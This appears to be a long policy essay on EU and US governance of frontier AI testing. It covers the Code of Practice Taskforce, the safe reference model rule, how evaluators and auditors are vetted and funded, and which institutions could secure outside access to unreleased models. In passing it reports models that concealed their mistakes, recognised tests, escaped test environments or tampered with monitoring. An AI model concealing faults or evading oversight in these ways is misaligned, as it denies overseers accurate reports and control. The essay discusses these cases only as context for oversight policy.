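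An engineer who was not at the meeting can therefore learn that the Office dislikes these clauses. A member could have asked what would count as exceptional and which safeguards would be enough, but she cannot learn either from these accounts.

Civil society waited longer for regular meetings with the regulator. The AI Act provides for an Advisory Forum, where companies, academics and campaign groups advise the Commission. Applications closed in September 2025, and civil-society organisations and researchers later wrote to the head of the AI Office about the delay in setting it up, according to Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. The forum held its second meeting on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The Taskforce had held its fourth meeting four months earlier.

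### Does the Taskforce influence what non-signatories must do?

The Taskforce has no formal power over companies that have not signed. Its comments on draft guidance do not replace the Office's public consultations, which are also open to non-signatories.

The Taskforce probably does have some influence in practice. A non-signatory writing a gap analysis, which compares its own measures with the Code's, needs to know how the AI Office understands the Code. If Meta relied on a marginal-risk clause, for example, the officials assessing its gap analysis would have told signatories in July that such clauses were only for exceptional cases, and they would be unlikely to apply a looser standard to Meta.

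The Code's definition of "best practice" could have a similar effect, because it depends on what providers of systemic-risk models accept among themselves. The definition includes all such providers, signatories or not, so Meta's opinion should count. But the Taskforce is an obvious place for companies to agree on best practice, and Meta has no seat there.

The AI Office is not known to have held any non-signatory to the Taskforce's interpretations, and some of those interpretations may be uncontroversial.

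The European Commission has published at least one detailed interpretation of the Code that everyone can use. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the commitment on who within a company is responsible for managing severe risks. It compares the Code's terms with practice in other safety-critical industries, and includes priorities for companies and a checklist. An engineer at Meta or a start-up can compare her employer's arrangements with the checklist as easily as an engineer at a signatory can. Similar reports on testing and evaluator access would make membership of the Taskforce matter much less.

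Signatories have a clearer advantage in learning about future changes to the Code. The European Commission has promised to share any changes to the text with them for their consideration, but has made no such promise to other companies. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027.

This disadvantage seems fair to Meta, since it could sign the Code and join the Taskforce at any time. Meta does not object to every EU code, as the European Commission lists it among the companies committed to a separate code on marking AI-generated content. The disadvantage is less fair to an engineer who builds on another company's model. Her company cannot sign the Code unless it provides or plans to provide a general-purpose model of its own, though its product may depend on how the Office interprets the Code.

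### Why the safe reference model rule favours established developers

A signatory can skip outside evaluation of a risk by comparing its new model with a "safe reference model", but only if it has "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The chapter assumes this visibility for the signatory's own models. For another company's model, it assumes visibility only if the signatory has everything needed to carry out the full risk assessment itself, including the weights.

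Suppose company A released a leading model in spring 2025 that scored 62% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, while company B has never released a leading model. In 2027 each builds a cheaper model that scores 60% on the same test. If the other conditions are met, A can run the benchmarks, justify the comparison with its old model in its Model Report, and release the new one without any outside test for biological risk.

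B's model has the same score, but B cannot see inside A's old model, so it has to find outside evaluators and give them time to work. This takes eight weeks under the Code's example periods of 20 business days for a public call and 20 for testing. B could save four weeks by publishing the call during training, but it would still have to pay for the evaluation and support the testers.

A keeps its advantage after release because it does not have to give evaluators free access to test its new model for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, A can also skip the public summary of its Model Report and the six-monthly updates to the AI Office. Each company must send updates on its own most capable models, so B might have to send them for its only model even if A had several better ones. B would not have to send an update if nothing relevant about the model had changed.

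This also reduces the safety information that reaches everyone else. A could release a model with no outside test and no summary under the Code, and engineers elsewhere would have to rely on whatever A chose to publish or California required it to publish.

B might be able to use someone else's open-weight model as its reference. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, a year before the Code, and reported training it with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold. B could run the model and test it thoroughly, but it would not have Meta's training data or full internal test results. It would therefore have to show that it knew enough about the model and leave a wider safety margin for the missing information. Llama 3.1 is far weaker than the best models of 2025, so the comparison would help B only with a fairly modest model. Smaller open models probably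 would not qualify, because the chapter uses "model" to mean one with systemic risk.

There is a good safety reason for treating A and B differently. A knows how it trained its old model and has watched people use it for two years. Two models with equal benchmark scores can differ in ways the benchmark misses. For example, one may have safeguards that are much easier to remove. B's disadvantage is also partly temporary, because once its model has passed the full assessment and the AI Office has the Model Report, B can use that model as a reference for its next one.

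The reason is weaker if no outsider ever tested A's old model. A then benefits from having released it before July 2025, while B must meet a standard that the reference model never had to meet. The rule also helps A most with cheap models behind the frontier, the kind a newcomer is most likely to build. A could give B the information needed for a comparison, but A has little reason to help a competitor reach the market two months sooner.

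This advantage depends more on being an established developer than on having signed. A start-up that has signed still lacks a reference model, while Meta, which has not signed, has several older models and could try to make a similar comparison in its gap analysis.

### Would more detail help attackers?

The main objection to telling non-signatories more is that a published document that Meta's staff can download is also available to people who want to get around the safeguards it describes. The exact prompts that defeated a filter, or the score at which a classifier blocks an answer, could save an attacker weeks of work.

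Companies also object on commercial grounds. A developer that has spent months designing tests may not want competitors to get them for free, and it might invest less in the next set if they did. Some safety information could also help rivals build more capable models. Anthropic gave this reason for the redactions in METR's assessment of its research in November.

Developers already publish a great deal of safety research, including experiments on test recognition in OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. An engineer at a small open-weight developer has full access to her own model's internals and can try similar experiments on it. She may do more with a good paper than an outside evaluator can with a week of queries.

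But published research is a poor substitute for the Model Report in one respect, because the company chooses what to publish. It has more reason to write a paper about a safeguard that worked than about three that failed. The failures would often be more useful to another developer, who might otherwise spend months repeating them.

The security objection also hardly applies to details such as how many times a company ran a test, or the finding that a certain kind of training hid bad behaviour instead of removing it. In the example of the model that concealed its mistakes, the signatory could keep the monitoring software's exact rules to itself but explain what kind of check revealed the problem and whether retraining worked, so that all three engineers would know what to look for.

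Measure 10.2 allows companies to remove material from their summaries for security or commercial reasons, and readers may be unable to tell which applied. Signatories could fix this by describing each removal and giving the reason. The largest US developers already have to do this in the documents they publish under California's law, so it would take them little extra work to do the same in their summaries under the Code.

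## Who decides which evaluators and auditors are qualified and independent?

A company that needs outside testing is the first to decide whether its testers are qualified and independent. Under the EU Code, it must explain its choice to the AI Office, which can object later. The White House accord has no rules on who may audit, so the company's choice will normally stand.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on the companies' own tests or on vendors they have selected. This is overstated, because government institutes and researchers the companies did not select also test models, though few of them see a model before release. The question of who vets evaluators is becoming more urgent. According to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us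 all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

Letting companies choose their testers first makes sense because they bear the loss if a tester leaks a model, and they know which skills a test needs. The Frontier Model Forum wants outside assessments to be "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose". But a company also gains from choosing a lenient tester, so someone else has to be able to check its choice.

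### What the EU Code's tests mean

The EU Code requires an evaluator to have the right expertise, experience and security, and to be independent of the signatory in its finances, operations and management.

Management dependence is fairly easy to recognise. A testing firm that a developer owns, or whose board the developer appoints, would fail.

Operational dependence is harder to define. It presumably means something narrow, such as relying on the developer's staff to run and score the tests. A literal reading would exclude everyone, because nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's help. Embedded evaluators are a difficult case even under the narrower reading. METR's staff at Anthropic, for example, reach their own conclusions but rely on the company's offices and internal tools. The AI Office has sought expert advice on embedded evaluations through the European Commission's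 *Call for participants* for a separate workshop.

The definition covers only dependence on the company whose model is being tested. An evaluator controlled by Google could therefore count as independent when testing an OpenAI model.

### The AI Office's plan to score evaluators

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. Experts from 19 of the 20 organisations it had selected took part, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. On 21 October the Office published a report responding to the experts' points.

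The Office wants evaluators to be qualified, with expertise in the subject and the skills to assess systemic risk, and independent, meaning free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Participants generally received the proposal well, but some had questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and, in particular, the criteria for financial and management independence.

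"Influence" is broader than the Code's "dependence". An evaluator who earns 2% of her income from a developer does not depend on it, but she might still be influenced if the developer were about to offer her a job. If the Office scores influence, it could mark down evaluators who meet the Code's definition.

It is better to score independence than to grade it pass or fail, because most evaluators have some connection with the industry. Adding this score to one for qualifications is risky, however. If one evaluator gets 9 out of 10 for qualifications and 3 for independence, and another gets 6 for each, both total 12, but the first might be skilled enough to find a serious danger and too close to the company to report it. Requiring a minimum score for each would avoid this problem.

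The Code does not mention scores, so a low one would not automatically disqualify an evaluator. However, the Office could give little weight to a low-scoring evaluator's test and ask the company that hired her what other evidence it had. The European Commission connects the use of external evaluators with the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks under Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act, although that provision does not mention evaluators. The Office describes the October report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

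Established evaluators had the best chance of shaping the criteria. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), open from 12 to 21 June, sought people with a record of high-quality evaluations or of influential work on AI governance, such as "prominent white papers". Members of the Office's existing Network of Evaluators could use a simpler application process. This was a sensible way to get expert advice quickly, but it gave newcomers little say in the criteria they will have to meet.

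The workshop did not cover the Scientific Panel or the experts whom the Commission may appoint to run its own evaluations. The panel's rule is stricter and simpler. Candidates could not work for, or have a contract with, any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. If the same rule applied to external evaluators, it would exclude anyone a developer pays.

### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

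Evaluators have also written a standard for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* on 4 December 2025. The non-profit Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

AEF-1 sets conditions for a particular evaluation and includes a checklist. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise what it requires:

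- **Access:** at least open-ended queries to the model, and ideally access to its internals.
- **Resources:** enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough.
- **Autonomy:** control over what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.
- **Transparency:** openness about the methods.

The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. "Control" is a weaker test than the Code's "dependence". An evaluator who earned nearly all her income from one developer would depend on it, even if it never gave her an order.

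AEF-1 is also flexible about access. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify when each kind of access is necessary.

The forum cites three evaluators as early adopters, Transluce, METR and SecureBio, and staff from each helped write the standard. This is normal for a young profession, since few other people know the work well enough to write rules for it. But evaluators fill in the checklist themselves, so completing it is a form of disclosure rather than outside certification.

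In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, with stricter terms for embedded evaluators. Under its terms, developers must not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them. Evaluators must keep full editorial control and be able to speak directly to the developer's board. A developer may redact findings only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

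Intellectual property is a large exception. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research, and could probably have justified much of the redaction under the letter's terms.

### Conflicts of interest that the checklist can miss

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1 has serious loopholes. One question on the checklist is whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the company last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts competing interests that arose in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper.

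METR's checklist for its November assessment of Anthropic recorded no simultaneous employment, even though one evaluator had discussed a job with the company. METR disclosed the discussions publicly, which the question about simultaneous employment didn't require. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts might have covered them, but a less careful evaluator could answer only the specific questions and disclose nothing more.

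Another gap concerns assessors in which a developer's rival has invested. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The EU Code has a similar gap. The gap matters for secrecy as well as fairness, because a developer has reason to worry about where its confidential information will go if a rival has invested in its assessor.

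Banning everyone with past industry ties would be a poor remedy because many of the people who know how to test the leading models learned to do it at the companies that build them. Medicine offers a more practical approach. Bak-Coleman cites two American heart associations whose rules let a panellist with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss a recommendation but not vote on it. Similarly, an AI evaluator who had recently left OpenAI could explain how its systems work while someone else decided how serious a finding was.

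### Who pays, and what pressure that creates

Evaluators need money for salaries and computing, and each source of it brings a different pressure.

| Source of support | Who can end it | Main pressure on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | The developer, by not renewing the contract | To keep a client |
| Free access or computing credits from the developer | The developer, perhaps during the work | To avoid tests or findings that might end the access |
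| Philanthropic grants | The donor, usually when the grant ends | To suit the donor's beliefs or investments |
| Government funding | Ministers or legislators | To suit government policy |

The Code allows developers to pay evaluators but sets no threshold for financial dependence. A firm with many clients can take a fee from one without depending on it. Treating every fee as dependence would exclude most commercial testers and leave the work to organisations with grants or public money.

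An evaluator's independence depends as much on its own size as on the size of the fee. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator €400,000 a year, and a critical report would reduce the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%. On average, the report would cost the evaluator €160,000 in income the next year. That is 32% of the budget of a group that spends €500,000 a year, but 4% for one that spends €4 million. The smaller group could truthfully say that its payment did not depend on its findings, yet it would have a strong reason to soften them.

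The open letter forbids payment that depends on the findings and calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The second condition matters more, because few contracts would openly promise a bonus for favorable findings. A fixed fee over several years would help, as would publishing the share of an evaluator's income that comes from each developer.

An evaluator who takes no fee can still rely heavily on a company for free model access or credits, and checking only for cash payments would miss this reliance. METR was not paid for its work at Anthropic, but it used Anthropic's models free of charge. Adan and colleagues count such credits as giving evaluators only partial control of their resources, because a provider can withdraw them.

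Adan and colleagues treat philanthropic grants more favourably, because evaluators control the money for the length of the grant. But Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if oil companies and their investors had similar links with the organisations that checked them.

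These views are compatible, because a grant can protect an evaluator from losing computing power halfway through a test while the donor's interests still affect which organisations exist. A donor with shares in a developer might prefer reassuring results, while one who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. Bak-Coleman gives no example of a donor changing a finding, and says his argument is about the structure and the public's trust in it. The standard in METR's own policy is similar. It is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

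It would be a modest improvement if evaluators disclosed their main donors and any large stakes those donors hold in AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to fund evaluators, which could go further by separating them from individual donors and clients.

Evaluators funded by any of these sources still need access. Even with a ten-year government grant, an evaluator has to persuade a developer to let her test its unreleased model, and she may worry about whether the developer will invite her back.

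### Could a three-person university group qualify?

Suppose a biologist, a machine-learning researcher and a doctoral student at a European university want to test a new model for biological risk before its release.

| Requirement under the EU Code | Could the group meet it? |
|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | Yes, for biology |
| Experience of testing models | Yes, if they have published good tests of other models |
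| Information security | Probably for work on the company's servers, but probably not for storing its most sensitive files |
| Protecting confidential information | Yes, if the university accepts the company's terms |
| Independence | Yes, unless the company funds their laboratory or has another close tie |

Three people are enough for serious work. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about 138 working days. But the three have to be free at the right time, because a company is unlikely to delay a launch until the end of term. If the two academics could each spare two days a week and the student worked full-time, the group would have only 36 working days in a four-week test.

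Requiring experience could exclude a new group, since the obvious way to gain experience testing leading models is to be allowed to test them. The group could instead test a model with published weights thoroughly and publish the work to show that its methods are sound.

Security is the most serious barrier. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards such as staff screening, encrypted file transfers and logs of server access and activity. A large testing organisation can employ someone to manage these, while a university group would depend on its department's ordinary computers and IT staff. The company could remove much of the burden by keeping the model and the results on its own servers. The group would still need to protect its notes, because they could include dangerous material such as a transcript in which a helpful-only model explains how to handle a pathogen.

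A confidentiality agreement could be a problem even if the researchers were willing to sign it. A doctoral student needs to publish, and her university's lawyers might reject a contract that let the company block her thesis.

The group could instead join a larger evaluator, with the biologist writing the questions and the partner running the tests. This would solve most of the security problem but might leave the group with little influence over the results. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Local researchers often supplied data, language skills and test questions, while outside institutions controlled the computing and the rules of the evaluation. Teams that designed an evaluation but did not control the resources to run it were at most partly independent.

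Governments divided the work similarly in a 2025 joint exercise. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tests on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record of it running the models. A university group in a partnership would therefore need the right to see the raw results and publish its own interpretation, as well as credit for its questions.

### The case for strict vetting

Lowering the requirements so that small groups qualify could make outside testing less reliable. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that one evaluator would find 80% of the time and another only 20%. A company that hired the weaker evaluator would have an 80% chance of a clean report, compared with 20% if it hired the better one. Customers who read only that "an independent evaluator found no serious danger" could not tell which evaluator the company had hired.

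A company that wanted a clean report could deliberately choose an unqualified evaluator, or a competent one that needed its business. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Strict standards for evaluators also matter for security, since one careless group with a helpful-only model could cause real harm.

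These are strong reasons to vet evaluators, but the security requirements should depend on what each evaluator can access. A group that only queries a model through the company's interface needs far less security than one that trains a helpful-only version or reads internal documents. The Code already allows different criteria for different kinds of access after release, and companies and the AI Office could take the same approach before release.

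Independence is different, because there is no reason to accept closer financial ties to developers from a small group than from a large one. Strict security rules could make evaluators more financially dependent on developers. If only four or five organisations could afford to meet the rules, developers would have few evaluators to choose from, and each evaluator would have few clients and could not easily afford to lose one.

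### Are government evaluators independent?

Government testers do not need a developer's money, but they can come under political pressure. The US centre that tested GPT-5, then called CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

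Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, had earlier reported a more formal change, in which the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help run the centre.

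Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. The administration has an interest in favorable findings because it negotiated the accord with six developers and has promoted it as a form of protection. The EU Code's definition of independence would not cover this problem, because CAISSI could be independent of OpenAI and still be unable to publish a finding that embarrassed the president.

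The evidence of interference is limited. The former officials spoke anonymously, and neither report describes a test result that the White House changed. The evidence is clearer that the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, before the news of the reporting arrangements, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped, so those arrangements may not be the cause.

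The centre has other problems that could explain its silence. The government hired and fired a director within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute is now acting director. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, ABC News reports. Some people think closer ties with the White House could bring it more money and attention. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to support it more, which could strengthen the centre but is slightly awkward because the centre tests OpenAI's models.

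A fixed term for CAISSI's director and a duty to publish findings by a set date would help protect its results from political editing. More money would let it test more models but would not provide that protection. Until CAISSI publishes again, outsiders cannot compare its results with those of the UK AISI or private evaluators, which would be the simplest way to notice if its reports had become too lenient.

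## Which institutions could keep access open?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves which outsiders see their unreleased models and internal records. Six kinds of institution could take over some of their control of that decision: private auditors, reviewers of safety frameworks, evaluators appointed by a regulator, authorities that vet researchers, shared testing facilities, and public records of who got access. These institutions differ most clearly when a company refuses access.

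Suppose the same university team of a biologist, a machine-learning researcher and a doctoral student wants three weeks of access to a helpful-only version of a new model, to test how much information it can provide about making pathogens. The developer sells the model in the EU, keeps its weights private and has not signed the EU Code. Today the team can only request access, and the developer can ignore the request.

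### Private auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for private auditing. It proposes that auditors, which could be businesses or non-profits, check a developer's safety claims against confidential evidence, much as accountants check a company's books. The auditors would examine the whole company. If they looked only at its main product, they could approve a well-guarded chatbot and the security of its public interface but miss poorly protected training servers or an internal version with wider permissions.

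The plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These describe how confident the auditor can be in a conclusion, so they are different from the access levels AL1 to AL3 that Charnock and colleagues proposed.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | Rough cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions through an API, with chain of thought, logits and control over classifiers; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
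| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access with safeguards removed; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to every model; any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
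| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend that all frontier developers meet AAL-1 and that the most advanced soon reach AAL-2. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

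The company would normally choose and pay a lead auditor, who could subcontract specialists. The board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the company changed something important, such as the model or its safety settings. If the company withheld evidence without a good reason, the auditor would count that against it (an "adverse inference"), as financial auditors already do.

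The main danger is capture, because an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If every client paid the same fees, an audit firm would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. Only 5 to 15 companies are likely to have systemic-risk duties under the AI Act, so a specialist firm might have to audit most of them to stay independent of any one.

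Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3. They also propose an oversight body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. They wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, but the six companies in the White House accord are due to hire their own auditors by 31 December, before any such system exists. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could win this business, including METR and Apollo Research, though the payment proposals would restrict those organisations too.

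The university team could get access only through an auditor. A lead auditor without a biologist might hire the team as subcontractors, and at AAL-2 they could test the model with its safeguards removed. But the developer has to appoint an auditor first. Meta, which has signed the accord but not the EU Code, has promised to appoint one. Alibaba has signed neither. An auditor cannot draw an adverse inference about a company that never hires one, so Brundage and colleagues suggest applying pressure through customers. Governments, for example, could require an audit before they buy an AI system.

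### Reviews of a company's own promises

A less ambitious reform is to have a third party check whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. If the framework required biological tests before every release, a reviewer would look for the test records, compare their dates with the release date and ask staff whether anyone had skipped a step. A separate "adequacy review" would assess whether the tests were any good.

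The company chooses and pays the reviewer and decides how far the review goes. In the simplest version, one of the Big Four accounting firms reads organisation charts and the company's public documents, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the most thorough version, accountants and technical experts return every 12 months, read internal reports, interview staff and inspect technical systems. The company then publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in the most important areas. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning such reviews.

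A review can help even before anyone reads the result. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees did better work when they expected an audit, and they note that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. Reviews could also reassure competitors, because a company that knew a rival was keeping its promises would have less excuse to use a marginal-risk clause.

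Limited evidence suggests that structured reviews find real problems. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried a set of interview questions and a scoring rubric on a firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and found issues specific to each system. However, neither tool resembles a frontier model, and neither organisation was protecting secrets as valuable as model weights.

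Companies are most likely to object that third parties could leak their information. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In one case, they write, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. The count averages about 12 incidents a year across all public firms and all kinds of third party, so it is weak evidence of the risk from one careful reviewer. Companies can log which files a reviewer opens, and banks and cloud providers already let outsiders review their security.

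A more serious weakness of compliance reviews is that a company can pass one by promising very little. A reviewer has ten chances to find a failure in a framework with ten precise commitments, but almost none in a vague framework. If compliance reviews became common without adequacy reviews, companies would have a reason to make their frameworks vaguer.

The university team would not get its three weeks this way, but it might learn whether outside tests of a helpful-only model had happened. A reviewer could establish this if the developer's published framework promises such tests and California's law obliges the developer to follow that framework.

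### Evaluators appointed by a regulator

The EU can already send outsiders to a company that refused to sign the Code. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel of independent experts. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may begin with a "structured dialogue" about the company's own tests and safeguards.

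Under its July 2026 regulation, the European Commission can demand employee-level access and specify which components a company must open, by what date, and how fast the connection must be. A company that refuses risks a fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there appears to be a breach of the AI Act.

The Commission can choose its experts by publishing a call for candidates, picking from a standing list without a further competition, appointing members of the Scientific Panel directly, or buying the service through public procurement. Panel members qualify through up-to-date scientific or technical expertise, according to *Article 68 Scientific panel of independent experts* (2024) on Springlex, a website that reproduces EU law. A company that may only object to an expert has much less power than one that chooses its own evaluator,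 because its objection can end the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify.

The panel can seek documents as well as tests. It can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider and share the answer, as far as the panel's work requires and with due regard for trade secrets (Springlex, *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office*, 2025).

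The developer's refusal to sign the code would not hurt the university team's chances of access and might help them, because the AI Office expects to make more access requests to non-signatories. If the team were on the standing list, the Commission could send it in to work with a helpful-only model for three weeks. If the developer had never made such a model, the Commission could ask for the weights, and the team could train away the model's refusals itself.

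But the team would be working for the Commission, which would presumably pay it and would decide which model to test and why. The rules would bind the team to confidentiality and give it no right to publish, so the doctoral student might be unable to use three weeks of work in her thesis.

The greatest difficulty is the Act's limited reach. It does not cover a company that keeps its model out of the EU, and its research exemption may exclude unreleased models. Euronews reported in October that the recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Enforcement capacity is also a problem. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission faced criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. Outside experts would add to the AI Office's 38-person enforcement team, but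 officials would still have to write each access decision and defend it if the company objected.

In October 2026, Hungary published an informal discussion paper calling for a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts, who would join while a company was still developing and testing a model. They could assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the work. Bede (2026) reports in *Tanács Zoltán* that Hungary's science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, considers voluntary promises from developers insufficient on their own. Tanács pointed out that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had himself called for independent outsiders to take part in development and testing.

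FAST would fill the gap in pre-release access that Article 92 may leave. It would also have a right to stay when a company wants it to leave, which METR lacks at Anthropic. It is unclear from the accounts of the proposal who would pay the team or what it could publish.

Most leading laboratories are in the United States, where EU officials have no right of entry. The EU could make access to laboratories a condition of selling in its market, but a developer might then launch later in Europe or not at all. Tanács responds that Europe would be far more effective acting together than country by country, and that the EU should seek an international agreement. Such an agreement has some support. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a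 possible international oversight body. According to Uuk, the US government opposes international regulation. Without its consent, FAST could probably enter only the laboratories that invited it.

### Researchers vetted by an authority

Unlike these arrangements, the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, lets researchers choose their own question. Article 40 requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, to give vetted researchers access to internal data for studies of systemic risks.

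A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, vets the applicants and then requests the data from the platform for them. Researchers must disclose who funds the project and commit to publishing the results, and they get only necessary and proportionate access, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide from HAKOM, Croatia's communications regulator. The commitment to publish is almost the opposite of the secrecy required of the Commission's experts under Article 92.

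The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) replaced an arrangement much like the one AI researchers have now. Access to platform data used to depend on the platforms' voluntary initiatives, which limited what anyone could study, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator.

The application process for researchers seeking platform data opened in October 2025. According to a Commission official quoted in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026), researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026, but nobody had yet obtained any data. The official thought the process was improving as guidance and support among applicants developed. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) describes a meeting on 19 May between the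 Commission, several national regulators and the platforms to help get the first requests started.

Some researchers have had their requests rejected. One group described its experience in the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) and recalled that many academics had seen Article 40(4) as a "holy grail" for obtaining data.

The delay has several causes. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers who took part in an 18-month pilot with the Commission and national regulators, reports that significant barriers remained even after the detailed rules arrived. These included poorly aligned incentives, the platforms' much greater resources, and bottlenecks in handling requests.

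One likely bottleneck is Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The regulator of the country where a platform is established makes the final decision on a researcher, and Ireland was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in September 2025 (Coimisiún na Meán, *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access*, 2025). The Irish regulator expected so many applications that it encouraged researchers elsewhere in the EU to apply first to their own country's regulator, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the application (Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* describes both routes).

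The DSA can be enforced against large platforms, but they can evidently take a long time to comply. The Commission fined the platform X €120 million for breaching the Act. *The DSA Two Years On*, by the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, calls this the first fine under the DSA. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its duties on transparency and researchers' data access, and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). That period ends in mid-January 2027.

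Article 40 as it stands would not help the university team. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, records that the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of designated services in August 2026. But ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI, which has signed the EU Code. It is also listed as a search engine, and Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, explains that the law has no separate category for very large AI platforms.

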